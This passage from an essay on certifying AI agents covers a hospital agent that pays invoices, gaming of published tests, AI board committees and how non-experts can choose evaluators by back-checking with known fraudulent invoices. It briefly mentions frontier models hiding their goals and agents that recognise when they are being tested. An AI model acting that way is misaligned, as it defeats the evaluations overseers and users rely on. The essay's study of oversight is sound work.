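Publishing methods also makes it easier to cheat. Banks that had the rating agencies' models could build securities that only just passed. A certifier could limit this by publishing the kinds of test it uses but keeping the test invoices secret. Reporting only a single score is a bigger problem for the hospital. An agent that always stops 19 kinds of fraud and never stops the twentieth could score 95%. If the twentieth is a fraudulent change of bank account, the treasurer needs to know that, and protecting the developer's trade secrets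 doesn't justify withholding it.

Langenbucher also proposes an AI committee, similar to an audit committee, to connect the gatekeeper with the company it checks. An audit committee shields the auditor from managers who dislike the auditor's findings. An AI committee would also have to translate between data scientists and directors, who share less vocabulary than accountants and directors do. In a review of company disclosures that she cites, the share of companies that gave a board committee responsibility for AI rose from 11% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. But she admits that people who are both independent and knowledgeable about AI are hard to find.

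The hospital could set up its own committee of this kind, made up of the treasurer, a clinician and an outside engineer who has never worked for the developer. Its main job would be to translate findings such as "the agent met the criterion for input validation" into plain warnings such as "the agent will accept whatever bank details are in our records". But this helps only if the directors act on the warnings they understand, which Enron's audit committee did not do.

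### Can a non-expert choose the right expert?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) that money does not reliably buy expertise, because people without expertise cannot tell real experts from those who only claim to be. His argument casts doubt on all of these proposals. If the hospital cannot judge the agent, it probably cannot judge the certifier either. Turning to an accreditation body, an insurer or an outside engineer does not solve the problem, since someone has to choose them too.

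The argument is strongest when experts disagree and nothing will soon show who was right. If one evaluator says a frontier model is hiding its goals and another says it is not, a legislator can judge the evaluators by little except their manner, credentials and friends. Paying more would attract more candidates, including more impostors.

But people can often check a result they could not have produced. The treasurer does not know how to audit an AI agent, but she knows many of the ways people defraud hospitals. She could prepare 40 fraudulent invoices, mix them with genuine ones and ask two certifiers to predict which the agent will pay. She could then run the agent on a test account. If one certifier is right about 36 of the fraudulent invoices and the other about 22, she has learned which is better at this task without understanding either one's methods. The Gujarat regulator used back-checks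 in much the same way to decide which auditors to pay more.

Track records are less reliable, because luck can look like skill. If 100 certifiers each make five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about three will get all five right, and those three will advertise it. A useful record has to be long and include the certifier's failures. AI certifiers have no such record yet, and a good record with last year's agents may be weak evidence of how well a certifier will judge a new agent that can recognise a test.

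Wentworth's objection therefore applies most strongly to choosing evaluators for frontier models, because nobody can prepare the equivalent of the 40 known frauds for dangers that no one has yet seen. A public body could still test evaluators on problems whose answers it knows and rule out those who fail, but it would be choosing among the rest partly on trust.
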